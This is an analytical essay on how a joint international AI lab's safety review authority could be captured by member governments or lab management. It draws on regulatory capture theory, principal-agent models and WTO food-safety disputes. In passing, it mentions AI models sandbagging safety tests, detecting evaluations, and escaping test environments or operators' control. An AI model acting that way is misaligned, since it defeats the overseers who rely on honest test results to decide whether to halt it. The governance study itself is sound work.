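# Capture of an International AI Lab's Safety Authority by Member States and by Lab Management

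## What would an international AI lab's safety authority do, and what counts as capturing it?

A joint international AI lab is a research organisation that several governments own, fund and govern together, and that trains its own advanced AI models. It is usually compared to CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, whose member states jointly pay for machines that few of them could afford alone. An AI lab's members would share the cost of a very large stock of computing chips and of training runs, the weeks or months of computation in which a model learns from data. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) listed a "joint AI megaproject" among the ways governments could direct computing power towards useful ends.

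No international AI lab exists yet, though Europe may soon have one. Seven countries launched the European Future AI Lab (EFAI) in Paris at the start of December 2026. Élysée's press release, *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), describes it as a public-private venture. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) describes a non-profit project that combines public computing time with €800 million of private commitments over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at more than €1 billion and the start of work in the second quarter of 2027. For now, we can only infer from other institutions how well a joint lab's safety arrangements would hold up.

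It helps to distinguish the lab from an international oversight body, which would set rules for models that others build and check compliance. The standard comparison for such a body is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors verify that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Writers on AI draw on precedents for both the lab and the oversight body, as *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes, and some combine them in hybrid designs. The title of *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists an IAEA-style agency separately from a US-led partnership.

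In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for stronger control of frontier models (the most capable at the time) and asked UN member states to explore a new international institution. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) describes an institution that would set standards, help verify compliance and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. It does not give the institution a role in training models. The United States and China had not signed when Stanciuc (2026) checked the list of signatories for *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

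This difference matters for capture because an oversight agency halts training runs at other organizations, while a lab's own safety authority would be halting its colleagues' work on behalf of the governments that had paid for it.

### The authority's job, step by step

Three parties matter inside the lab. The member states are the governments that own, fund and vote in it. Management is the director and senior staff, who run the research and are accountable for its progress. The safety authority must approve defined steps, such as large training runs and releases, and can stop them. Economists would call the member states the authority's principals, meaning the parties on whose behalf it acts. Having several principals is awkward because they may want different things.

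In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) sets out a procedure for a single project under US government control to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which she defines as AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, would have the final say. A lab with many owners would need a treaty or charter instead of an act of Congress, but much of the rest could carry over.

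Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a checkpoint before training starts, once the plans for the run are final, and another when the first and largest phase of training ends. A third would come before the lab's own staff may use the model, for instance to speed up research, and there would be another whenever someone wants to give the model access to more systems, data or computing power. Reviewing only finished products would be too late for some of the dangers she has in mind, since someone could steal a model, or it could escape its operators' control, long before public release.

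At each checkpoint the technical team submits a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Nuclear regulators can tie such an argument to a number. In the United States, a reactor's designers must show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. AI has no agreed figure, so Hastings-Woodhouse would have the board set its own thresholds, perhaps with less tolerance for an irreversible loss of control than for other harms. That is sensible, but it means a party that wants a softer authority can quietly push for looser thresholds without contesting any individual decision.

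Next, the authority asks for tests, which might check whether the model can help an amateur build a biological weapon or whether it tries to escape its test environment. Hastings-Woodhouse would add a risk-monitoring team, separate from the people who manage the risks, to estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint. The results will often be hard to interpret, because models can sometimes detect that they are being tested and may underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The authority therefore has to decide how far to trust a result that shows no danger, and it depends on whoever designed and ran the test for much of what it knows.

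The safety authority can then approve the step, approve it with conditions, or stop it. A condition might confine the model to certain internal uses, or keep it off the internet until the team has an emergency plan. In Hastings-Woodhouse's design, checkpoint decisions need a supermajority of the board, while lower-risk decisions that the project can reverse need only a simple majority.

The builders bear the burden of proof at every stage. If the team cannot make its case, the project does not proceed, whether the system is dangerous or nobody yet knows how to show that it is safe. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that in 2025 nobody could write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those then in use, and she concludes that pauses are likely. This is the right default for a cautious designer, but it allows a board member who wants to stop a run for some other reason to call the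 case unconvincing without demonstrating a danger. While the science is immature, nearly every safety case will have gaps that such a member can cite.

Because some dangers need a response before the next checkpoint, Hastings-Woodhouse would let any member of the technical staff halt a training run immediately by instructing a designated colleague. Longer halts would need approval from progressively more senior people, with a written justification due within the hour and the board as the last resort. She also proposes a dissent channel, a formal procedure for staff to contest technical or policy decisions. In Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), nine AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic among them, made a related commitment to mechanisms that can shut a model down, including during training and internal use. Deciding who may order a shutdown, and on what grounds,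 is harder than building a working mechanism.

### What counts as capture

A body is captured when a party it exists to check gains lasting control of its decisions and uses that control against the body's founding purpose. The term comes from the study of regulated industries, and writers on AI now use it too. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) names capture by industry as a risk that any AI governance institution would have to take into account.

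In a joint lab, each member government is both one of the authority's principals and one of the interests the authority must check. These roles are compatible because the authority's purpose belongs to the members jointly. France, for example, is entitled to its share in deciding what the authority is for, but to no extra say when the authority reviews a French project.

Much influence is therefore legitimate. Members may set risk thresholds through the charter's procedures, submit evidence and argue about it. Management may show that a test was badly designed. Members may even stop a training run for reasons unrelated to safety evidence. Hastings-Woodhouse would let the US president halt training because of a diplomatic crisis, and a joint lab's members could hold a similar power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft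 treaty for an oversight regime, places a technical body under an Executive Council whose members, at first the United States and China, each hold an openly political veto. Such a veto may be unwise, but a government uses it in its own name, and others can compare its decision with the experts' finding. Capture begins when a government gets the experts to issue its political decision as a finding about safety.

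Honest error is different from capture. A panel that approves a dangerous model because the model sandbagged its tests has made a mistake, possibly a terrible one, but nobody controlled the panel. Such mistakes should not consistently benefit any particular party, and the people who made them should change course when better evidence arrives.

Ordinary disagreement is the hardest case to distinguish from capture, because experts are far apart. Hastings-Woodhouse quotes the AI company Anthropic as saying that building safe advanced AI could be anything from very easy to impossible. Two competent reviewers can read the same safety case and vote in opposite ways, and a reviewer who votes no nine times out of ten may have a strict standard. A reviewer would raise suspicion by rejecting evidence when one country stands to gain and accepting the same evidence when another does. A single decision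 will seldom reveal this pattern, which is one reason the definition includes the word "lasting".

### Two errors and two routes

The authority can err by stopping work or by allowing it. An unjustified stop is a refusal or halt that the safety evidence does not support, and an unjustified approval is permission to proceed without that support. Both terms refer to the evidence the authority had, or could have obtained by asking, on the day it decided, so later outcomes do not settle whether a decision was justified. A refusal can be reasonable even if the model later proves harmless, and an approval can be reckless even if no harm follows.

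The two errors also have different consequences. A mistaken halt usually wastes time and money, but the lab can lift it, whereas a mistaken approval could, in the worst case, let a model permanently escape human control. This is a strong argument for rules that favour stopping, though it weakens if a less careful competitor outside the lab uses the delay to get ahead.

A member state may want the safety authority to wrongly delay some projects and wrongly approve others. A government gains from delay if its national AI industry competes with the lab, or if it fears that a particular model will mostly benefit a rival member, and a safety objection is a respectable way to get that delay. The same government may at the same time want quick approval for a project that its own researchers lead or that serves its own ministries. It can exert influence as an owner does, through money, votes and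 a say in who sits on the authority.

Management usually wants only approvals from the safety authority, because a director is responsible for progress and a stopped run means idle machines and a missed date. A director may occasionally welcome a halt to a project that competes with a favourite one. Management also has different means of influence. Managers share a mission with the reviewers, see them every week, and control much of the information that goes into the safety case. They also set the timetable, so they can exert schedule pressure, which is the influence of a fixed date or a race on what reviewers ask, hear and decide. Even without threats, the likely result is captured assent, in which reviewers agree because of pressure, dependence or filtered information rather than because the evidence persuaded them.

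Hastings-Woodhouse worries about both errors even in a project run by a single government. She warns that insiders might sabotage the work "under the guise of safety concern", and she expects the organisation's incentives to favour people with "less conservative safety assessments". She offers a weaker rule under which staff could only request a pause and wait for a quick review, which would make sabotage harder but slow the response to a real emergency. She leans towards letting anyone halt work immediately, with senior approval for any halt longer than an hour. Her reasoning is careful and draws on interviews with experts and on practice in aviation and manufacturing, but nobody has tried the arrangement on an AI project of this kind, let alone one run by several governments.

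### An illustrative lab

In this invented example, which describes no real proposal, a lab run by a director has seven member states, A to G, with voting shares of 40, 20, 15, 10, 5, 5 and 5 per cent. A seven-seat safety panel must approve each large training run and each release. Approval needs five votes, so three seats can block it.

If an interested party can buy or direct votes on the seven-member review panel, the number it needs depends on how the reviewers would honestly vote. Approval takes five votes, so if all seven would approve a run, the party must control three to stop it. If all seven would refuse, it must control five to force the run through. The rule therefore makes a false stop easier to arrange than a false approval, as its designers presumably intended. This difference disappears when opinion is closely divided. If the honest vote would be five to two in favour, one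 captured seat stops the run. If it would be four to three in favour, the run should fail, but one captured seat is enough to approve it. Capture takes the fewest seats in close cases, which are also the cases where an outsider would find either result believable.

If the members decide ordinary business by a simple majority of voting shares, A needs only the support of B or C to win. To outvote A, B, C and D must vote together with at least two of the three smallest members. Under a two-thirds rule, A could block any decision alone.

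How much of that power the panel holds depends on who appoints the reviewers. If each member names one reviewer, E, F and G can together block any run with only 15 per cent of the shares, and C to G can approve one over the objections of A and B, who hold 60 per cent. If the members fill all seven seats by majority vote, A and B can choose the entire panel. If the director draws up the list of candidates, management helps select its own reviewers. The panel's voting rule is the same in all three cases, but the reporting line changes, meaning who appoints, directs, pays, appraises and can dismiss the reviewers.

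## What does the theory of regulatory capture predict, and what do its critics say?

Capture theory began as an explanation of why governments so often protect the industries they regulate. Most economists in the 1960s thought that regulators existed to serve the public and sometimes did it badly. George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which officials design and run mainly for the industry's benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article. Later writers attached it to him.

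Stigler's argument rests on concentrated gains and diffuse costs. By his figures, US limits on oil imports cost consumers at least $5 billion a year in higher prices, although $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the oil industry just as much. The loss was roughly $25 per American, too little to justify understanding the policy, let alone campaigning against it, while a refiner gained enough from the quota to justify a great deal of lobbying. Elections do not correct this, because people vote on everything at once. A politician who refuses favours to ten industries makes ten organised enemies, and the many voters who each gain slightly will barely notice.

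A joint lab would reproduce part of this pattern. Management has a large and immediate stake in each approval, while the people a dangerous release would harm are spread across the world and each bear a tiny share of the risk. Stigler's logic gives less reason to expect the member states to miss a takeover by management, because there may be only seven of them and each can pay officials to follow the safety authority's work. But one member can still get its way against the rest. Suppose a needless delay benefits a government with a competing AI company by 20 units and harms each of the other six governments by 5. The six lose 30 in total, more than the one gains, but each of them has less reason to oppose the delay than that government has to seek it.

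Stigler thought that industries often preferred a ban on new entrants to a subsidy, because a subsidy attracts new firms to claim a share of it. The US Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, had not admitted any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. A government with a national AI champion could similarly use a safety veto to protect it from competition. Political decisions can also favour small participants. Under the oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refineries could import 11.4 per cent of their daily input, while the largest could import only 3.8 per cent. A rule of one panel seat per member would similarly give a lab's smallest members disproportionate influence.

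Stigler's own evidence was mixed. State limits on truck weights in the early 1930s fitted his theory fairly well. They were tighter where short rail hauls put trucks in direct competition with railways, and looser where many farmers owned trucks. Together with road quality, these factors explained about half the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks. His evidence from occupational licensing was much weaker. He expected larger and more urban occupations to win licences earlier, but more than half of his estimates for eleven occupations were statistically insignificant, and he called the results "not robust". An anniversary essay in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, puts overclaiming first among five core weaknesses of Stigler's article.

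Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, qualified the claim in 1976, when consumer groups had grown powerful. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) recounts that he took a broader view, in which officials arbitrate among competing interests and do not always favour business. A safety authority that acted this way would satisfy no party completely. It might delay one member's project this year and approve a doubtful one for the same member the next, to keep enough support on all sides to survive.

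*Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) reports Peltzman's later point that rules with real health or safety benefits can also suppress competition. US companies must prove that new drugs are safe and effective, for example, and large established firms can bear that cost far better than small ones. By the same reasoning, a fully justified order to stop work at the lab may please a rival government. Somebody's gain from a decision is a reason to examine it more closely, but it does not show capture.

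### Capture without a bribe

In Stigler's theory, industries buy favours with votes and money. Later scholars described forms of capture that involve no such exchange. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sorts these into information capture and cultural capture.

In information capture, the regulated party shapes what the regulator knows. It can influence which questions come up or choose which facts to pass on. It can also overwhelm the regulator with material, a tactic that Wei and colleagues call information overload and trace to the legal scholar Wendy Wagner. A lab's management could do this without hiding anything. If it delivers a 4,000-page safety case three weeks before a training run is due to start, each reviewer would have to read more than 260 pages every working day to finish in time. In practice, the reviewers will rely on management's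 own summary.

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision, which depends on who has the information. A safety panel could keep all the voting rights in its charter and still lose real authority to the engineers who choose, run and interpret the tests.

Cultural capture is the legal scholar James Kwak's term for influence that works through shared identity, relationships and status. Even a reviewer acting in good faith may accept a claim more readily from someone who trained where she did, who is in her circle of friends, or whose standing in the field she admires. Few people can judge a frontier training run, and many of them have worked together, so the conditions for cultural capture would exist at a joint lab from the start.

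Wei and colleagues concede that this form is less clear-cut than the others, because industry may simply benefit from social ties it did nothing to create. If reviewers share management's optimism because they all went to the same graduate schools, management has not taken control of anything, yet the approvals may look the same as if it had. It is then unclear whether this counts as capture. The test that separates capture from honest error applies here too, and it is whether the shared outlook consistently favours management and survives contrary evidence.

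### The price of an honest report

Stigler ended his article by arguing that preaching to regulators was useless, and that anyone who wanted a different commission should change its political support and reward its members on a basis unrelated to their services to the industry. He did not work out how large the reward should be. In 1986 Jean Tirole developed a theory of collusion inside hierarchies that could be used to answer that question. He and Jean-Jacques Laffont applied it to the regulation of a monopoly in a 1988 paper, and their 1991 journal article of the same title reports the same main results.

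Their model has three tiers, with Congress as the principal, a regulatory agency as the supervisor, and a firm as the agent. The firm's costs are either low or high, and only the firm knows which. A firm with low costs can pass for one with high costs and keep the difference, which economists call a rent. Congress lacks the time and expertise to check, so it relies on the agency. The agency finds proof of the firm's true costs with some probability, and otherwise finds nothing. If it finds proof, the agency can show it to Congress or pretend that the search failed, but it cannot forge proof.

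Concealment can therefore profit the firm only when the agency has proof that its costs are low. Let S be what silence is worth to the firm, and let k be the share of each unit the firm spends that reaches the agency as something its staff value. The firm can offer at most k times S. If R is the extra reward that Congress gives for a report containing proof, the agency will report honestly when

R > k × S.

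If concealment is worth 100 to a lab's management, and 30 per cent of that can reach the safety authority as favours, the authority's reward for honesty must be at least 30. A reward of exactly 30 is enough because Laffont and Tirole assume that an indifferent agency tells the truth. The share is below 100 per cent because open bribery risks prosecution, an expensive dinner is worth less to an official than its price in cash, and most officials feel some discomfort about betraying their duty.

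The lab's founders can raise R, reduce k by blocking the routes that favours take, or reduce S by making silence worth less. Laffont and Tirole find that a sensible principal will reduce the stakes. In their model, Congress does this by paying firms that appear to have high costs on terms closer to simple reimbursement. This makes it less profitable for other firms to pose as high-cost, but it also gives the firms paid this way less reason to keep their costs down. The lab's equivalent is a director whose budget, bonus and reputation do not depend on any single launch. If that cuts the value of concealment from 100 to 40, the required reward falls from 30 to 12, but the director also has less reason to hurry.

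Congress could make silence worthless with a firmer policy of refusing to buy from any firm that appears to have high costs, since a low-cost firm would then gain nothing by pretending its costs were high. Laffont and Tirole point out that this works only when the public can do without the product. Similarly, members of an AI lab can credibly cancel a doubtful run if they have other ways of getting what they want, but if the lab is their only route to advanced AI, management knows they can't do without it.

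The reward must be even larger if reviewers can agree in advance not to look for problems. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) study a supervisor who accepts a favour in advance and stops monitoring, in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*. Suppose a test has a one in five chance of exposing a serious problem, and running it costs the reviewers effort worth 2. They must run the test five times on average to earn one reward, so the reward must cover an extra 10 in effort and exceed 40 instead of 30. Bac and Kucuksenel find that the principal can ignore this kind of collusion when monitoring takes little effort and is likely to find something. Tests for dangerous abilities in AI models may take a lot of effort and be unlikely to find anything, especially if the models deliberately underperform.

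The reward needed also changes when a panel decides. In the invented lab, there are seven reviewers and approval takes five votes. If all seven honestly opposed a run, management would have to divide its 30 among five of them, so a reward just above 6 for each reviewer would protect the decision. If four already supported the run, management could spend the whole 30 on one more, and the reward would again have to exceed 30. This calculation assumes that favours divide like money, but a director can be friendly to five reviewers at once.

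The biggest difficulty in applying Laffont and Tirole's model to AI is its assumption that the agency cannot invent a finding. This assumption makes it safe to reward the agency for reporting. Much of the evidence about AI is harder to verify, so a panel that earns 30 whenever it objects has a reason to object to everything. To avoid paying for unjustified stops, the lab would have to reward findings that someone else can reproduce, whether they support the run or count against it.

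Rewarding both kinds of finding also follows from how the model treats rival interests. Laffont and Tirole add a group of residents who want the firm to produce less because it pollutes. The firm wants the agency to hide proof of low costs, while the residents want it to hide proof of high costs because Congress would order less output without that information. Both groups benefit from Congress's ignorance, so their pressures can compound instead of cancelling out. In a joint lab, management might want to hide a failed test, and a rival government might want to hide a convincing pass. Who benefits from silence depends on what happens when no finding is reported. If a project cannot proceed without proof of safety, as Hastings-Woodhouse proposes, silence alone helps the rival government, while management would need to keep one bad result out of an otherwise persuasive case.

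### Careers, access and esteem

Few people expect a director to bribe a reviewer with cash. Laffont and Tirole describe money bribes as feasible but uncommon, and give more weight to future jobs, personal relationships and an industry's willingness not to criticise the agency in public. They quote a former US assistant secretary of defence who said that an officer who was too strict with contractors might damage his chances of a second career.

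In *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) model a firm that deals with regulators repeatedly, and find that it may prefer promising them jobs to bribing them because jobs are publicly visible. When a lenient regulator moves to a good position, the next one can see that the firm keeps its promises, so no secret agreement is needed. AI companies pay well enough for this mechanism to matter. Governments can use it too, since a civil servant on loan to the safety authority will usually return to a ministry that controls her next promotion.

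Management can also reward a cooperative reviewer with access, such as early use of a new model, a share of the lab's computing power, or a place in the meetings where researchers discuss results before publishing them. Losing this access also makes a reviewer worse at her job, because she learns about problems later. She can therefore tell herself, with some justification, that staying on good terms with management serves safety.

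Esteem may be the hardest favour to counter. Laffont and Tirole assume that a favour is worth less to the agency than it costs the firm, so k stays below 1. But praise takes almost no effort for a famous researcher to give and may mean a great deal to a younger colleague. For such favours k could exceed 1, in which case the cash reward for honesty would have to be larger than the whole value of concealment. A lab can also offer esteem by honouring reviewers whose objections hold up, though its charter can't make their colleagues think well of them.

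### Owners who also profit

Laffont and Tirole assume that Congress wants what is best for society. They call this "clearly an oversimplification" and defend it as a first step. It is a much greater oversimplification for an international lab, whose owners expect to use what it builds. In the model, Congress dislikes leaving a rent to the firm, but a member state may share in that rent through better AI models for its ministries or contracts for its companies.

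The principal may then decline to pay for honesty. Suppose members A and B of the invented lab, who together hold a majority, would gain 50 from an early release and expect to bear little of the harm if it goes wrong. A reward of 30 would persuade the safety authority to reveal a bad result, but A and B don't want to hear it. Laffont and Tirole's equation would still be correct, but they would have no reason to satisfy it, and they could vote the reward down without speaking to a reviewer.

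Their paper suggests one possible answer, which is to limit the scope of the regulators' authority where no party is benevolent, though they left the question to later work. For a lab, this suggests that the founders should fix the reviewers' terms, pay and evidence standards in the charter, before any member knows which projects it will want to protect or delay. Founders who do not yet know whether they will be ahead or behind have more reason to be fair. That advantage shrinks if one country already leads when the negotiations begin.

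Joint ownership also creates difficulties that ownership by a single government does not. *Delegation and Agency in International Organizations*, a 2006 collection edited by Darren Hawkins and colleagues, distinguishes a collective principal, whose members must agree on one instruction to their agent, from multiple principals, each of which has its own contract with the agent. A joint lab would probably have both. Its council would be a collective principal with one budget and one mandate for the safety authority. A member that also lends staff, hosts the data centre or supplies the chips would have separate influence over the authority, which the council could not remove by a vote.

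Disagreement within a collective principal gives the agent more room to act on its own, which can protect both honest and captured reviewers. If the invented lab required a two-thirds majority to dismiss a reviewer, member A could stop the other six from dismissing a captured reviewer, or from dismissing an honest one over an unwelcome finding.

The safety authority itself needs oversight. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) propose an independent supervisor inside each frontier lab with the power to halt certain actions, but acknowledge that it would depend on the lab for information, access and expertise. Outsiders might also struggle to judge its work. They therefore want rules on who pays, appoints and can dismiss the supervisor, and they accept that there is no final checker. The paper draws on banking and other older institutions and reports no trial in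 an AI lab. Three of the four researchers disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review.

### The critics' case

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), offer the most developed reply to capture theory. They argue that scholars and politicians allege capture too readily, often because a regulator made a decision that an industry liked. In their view, anyone alleging capture has to show that the industry meant to turn the regulator away from the public interest and that its actions had this effect. This standard would exclude many cases that Stigler's followers assumed were capture.

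Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Capture is weak if special interests make a regulator less useful but the public is still better off with it than without it, and strong if the public would do better to abolish or replace it. In a joint lab, a panel might be too lenient with the host country's projects but still stop the most dangerous runs. Such a panel needs repair, but members might dismantle it if they treated every sign of bias as proof of strong capture.

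Wei and colleagues warn that some companies allege capture for their own benefit, and a government whose project has just failed a safety review would be tempted to do the same. The theory makes such a charge hard to refute. In Laffont and Tirole's model, no collusion occurs when the principal sets the reward correctly, and the threat shows up only in the rules that prevent it. Tirole compared visible collusion to the tip of an iceberg. A critic can fairly respond that the theory needs other evidence, because it predicts little visible collusion whether the danger is large or small.

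Evidence of regulatory capture in AI policy was thin in 2024. In January and February of that year, Wei and colleagues interviewed policy experts, mostly in the United States, none of whom then worked for a company that developed general-purpose AI. Agenda-setting came up as a channel of industry influence in 15 of the 17 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, information management in 9, and cultural capture through status in 7. Still, most of the experts did not think industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI. The counts are only a rough guide to what informed people worried about, partly because the interviewers had shown them a table of possible channels beforehand.

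The experts feared weak regulation, or none, more than the excessive regulation that Stigler had in mind. They also named 14 goals that AI regulation should serve, which illustrates how hard it is to tell when policy has departed from the public interest. A lab's safety authority should be easier to judge, because its charter can give it a narrower purpose than a country's AI policy can have.

In the more recent *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) are more alarmed and want policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. They list 27 mechanisms of capture and identify 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. They also see governments as participants, and the appeal to national interest was among the three justifications they found most often. In a lab owned by governments, the same appeal could support both a veto against a foreign rival and an exemption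 for a domestic project. Birhane and colleagues state plainly that the study does not measure how much capture occurs. The counts depend on which articles the researchers chose and on what journalists thought worth reporting.

Critics of capture theory make their strongest case when they defend close contact between regulators and the people they regulate. Wei and colleagues describe some industry participation as inevitable and desirable, because it gives officials technical knowledge and shows them what companies are doing. An authority that kept its distance from a lab's engineers might avoid cultural capture but approve a dangerous run because nobody on the panel understood it. A lifelong ban on industry jobs would also deprive the authority of expertise, since many of the best candidates would refuse to serve. De Chiara and Schwarz find that letting regulators take such jobs on conditions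 tied to what they reported is usually more efficient than banning the move. A lab could apply this by allowing a reviewer who had documented a serious objection to leave for industry at once, while requiring one who had approved everything to wait.

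## How can a government use a safety veto to hold back a rival?

A government that blocks a rival's project on safety grounds may fear the project or may only want to delay the rival, and its vote looks the same either way. This problem is familiar in trade law, where a country can protect its farmers from competition by banning foreign food as a danger to health.

The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures*, or SPS agreement, covers the measures that governments take against diseases, pests and contaminated food. It took effect in January 1995, along with the World Trade Organization (WTO) itself. A government can challenge another's measure before a panel, usually of three people, who hear evidence and take advice from scientists. Until 2019 the loser could appeal on points of law to a standing Appellate Body. These disputes are the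 longest public record of governments being accused of disguising protectionism as safety.

### What the agreement requires

Six provisions matter most here:

- Article 2.2 requires a scientific basis. A government may not keep a measure in place without sufficient scientific evidence.
- Article 2.3 forbids arbitrary discrimination between countries where similar conditions prevail, including between a government's own territory and someone else's. It also forbids disguised restrictions on trade.
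- Article 5.1 requires governments to base their measures on a risk assessment, which may be their own or one that another government or an international organisation carried out.
- Article 5.5 requires consistency, so a government may not treat comparable risks very differently without a good reason.
- Article 5.6 forbids measures that restrict trade more than the government's chosen level of protection requires.
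- Article 5.7 allows provisional measures when there is too little evidence to assess a risk. The government must then look for more evidence and review the measure within a reasonable time.

The agreement lets each government choose its own level of protection, with no limit on how cautious it may be. The tests check whether the government's measures fit that level and the evidence. The complaining government must first present a plausible case, and the other must then rebut it.

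### Australia's salmon ban

In 1975 Australia banned salmon imports unless exporters had treated the fish to prevent disease. The rule allowed smoked and other heat-treated salmon but kept out fresh, chilled and frozen salmon. Canada wanted access, so Australian quarantine officials studied the risk from wild Pacific salmon. Their draft report of May 1995 recommended letting the fish in under certain conditions, but their final report of December 1996 recommended keeping the ban, and the director of quarantine kept it.

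A panel ruled for Canada in June 1998. Four months later, the Appellate Body reached much the same result in the WTO's *Australia* (1998) but corrected the panel's reasoning on several points.

The appeal judges held that an assessment of disease risk must identify the diseases and the harm they could do, evaluate how likely they are to arrive and spread, and evaluate that likelihood again under each safeguard the government might use. Australia's final report did the first. On likelihood, it often gave only vague statements that something could happen, and the judges wanted a probability, in words or numbers. The report also listed five policy options, from heat treatment to gutting, with no assessment of how much each would reduce the overall risk. One of the panel's scientific advisers thought the final report gave more weight to unknowns than the draft had. The judges answered that unknowns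 do not excuse a government from assessing the risk. The ban therefore broke Article 5.1 and, by implication, Article 2.2.

A complaint about consistency under Article 5.5 succeeds only if the government applies different levels of protection to comparable situations, the difference is arbitrary or unjustifiable, and it results in discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade. Australia argued that situations are comparable only if they share both a disease and its consequences. The judges required only one of the two, and a single shared disease was enough.

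This let Canada compare its salmon with other fish that Australia admitted, including frozen herring for bait and live ornamental fish. The evidence suggested that both were at least as risky as salmon imported for food. Australia had no good explanation for treating them more leniently, so Canada had met two parts of the test.

For the third part, the panel had relied on three "warning signals" and three additional factors. The Appellate Body reviewed them one at a time.

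| What the panel relied on | What the Appellate Body decided |
|---|---|
| The difference in protection was arbitrary | A valid warning, though not proof |
| The difference was large, with a ban on salmon and entry for bait and ornamental fish | A valid and separate warning |
| Australia had no proper risk assessment | A strong indication that health was not the real concern |
| Australia discriminated between salmon and other fish | Excluded, because it repeated the first warning |
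| Officials reversed the draft recommendation without explaining why | Valid in combination with other factors |
| Australia might not control the movement of salmon inside its own borders | Valid, but with little weight |

The five that survived were together enough to show a disguised restriction. The panel had suggested that pressure to protect the Australian salmon industry might explain the reversal between the two reports, but Canada did not have to prove what any official intended. This test is easier to meet than Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture, which requires proof of intent. It is also more practical for a safety authority, whose members will rarely leave a written record of a bad motive.

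The Appellate Body could not decide whether Australia's ban was stricter than necessary. Australia had said that it wanted very low risk but not zero risk, while a complete ban implied zero. The panel had inferred Australia's aim from the ban, but the Appellate Body rejected this because choosing the level of protection is "a prerogative of the Member concerned". Canada still had to show that a milder measure would achieve Australia's aim, and the Australian report contained no comparison of the options that could settle the question. That omission had put Australia in breach of Article 5.1, but it also helped Australia avoid a finding under Article 5.6.

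DFAT's *Australia*, the Australian foreign ministry's summary, reports that Australia missed its eight-month deadline for complying, then lifted the ban in July 1999 while tightening quarantine requirements for several species of fish. Canada went back to the panel, which in February 2000 accepted ten of Australia's eleven new measures but rejected a rule that only "consumer-ready" salmon could leave quarantine. The panel also faulted a separate ban by the state of Tasmania. The two governments settled in May 2000, more than four and a half years after Canada first requested consultations.

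### Hormones and apples

The dispute over beef hormones took far longer, and the evidence of bad faith was weaker. The European Community banned meat from cattle treated with growth hormones. The ban applied to European farmers and, from 1989, to imports. The United States and Canada complained to the WTO in 1996, and in early 1998 the Appellate Body ruled that the ban lacked a proper risk assessment. European officials had studies suggesting that the hormones could cause cancer, but these did not evaluate the specific risk from residues in meat. The Appellate Body also overturned the panel's finding that the ban was a disguised restriction on trade, partly because it accepted that Europeans were genuinely anxious about cancer.

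The European Union (EU) kept the ban anyway. In July 1999 the WTO authorised the United States to retaliate. The US trade representative's *Measures concerning meat and meat products (hormones)* records duties of 100 per cent on European goods worth $116.8 million a year. Canada received permission to retaliate up to C$11.3 million, according to the European Commission's *WT/DS48*. The EU amended its law in 2003, argued that it now complied, and challenged the sanctions. A mixed ruling in 2008 left both the ban and the sanctions in place. In 2009, after twenty years, the United States agreed to phase out its extra duties in return for better access for beef from untreated cattle, while the EU kept its ban.

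Japan's dispute with the United States over apples was shorter. Japan feared fire blight, a bacterial disease of fruit trees, and accepted American apples only from inspected orchards with a 500-metre buffer zone. The United States complained in 2002 and won before the panel and the Appellate Body in 2003, because the evidence did not show that ripe, healthy-looking apples would carry the disease to Japanese orchards. A panel rejected Japan's revised rules in June 2005, and the two governments settled that summer.

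Japan had also tried to defend its rules as provisional measures under Article 5.7. The Appellate Body replied that this article applies when there is too little evidence to assess a risk, which is different from scientists being unsure about the answer. Researchers and growers had about 200 years of experience with fire blight.

### China and Japanese seafood

On 24 August 2023 Japan began releasing treated water from the wrecked Fukushima nuclear plant into the Pacific, and China suspended all imports of Japanese seafood the same day. China called the ban "an emergency action" to protect public health in its notice to the WTO, according to Asia Business Daily's *China Notifies WTO of Suspension on Japanese Seafood Imports*. Until then, China had bought more than a fifth of Japan's seafood exports.

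The trade-law scholar Tsuyoshi Kawase, in *China's Ban on Imports of Japanese Fishery Products*, applied the tests and concluded that China would probably lose. The IAEA had found that the release would have a negligible effect on people and the environment, and Japan's limit for radioactive substances in food was ten times stricter than the international standard. China could rely on its own scientists, even if they held a minority view, but their work would have to be about as credible as the IAEA's. China would struggle to claim that its ban was provisional, since Japan had announced the release in April 2021 and the IAEA had published several reviews. Kawase also cited reports that Chinese nuclear plants discharged more than six times as much tritium, the radioactive form of hydrogen that the treatment cannot remove, so China would have to show that restricting only Japanese fish was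 consistent.

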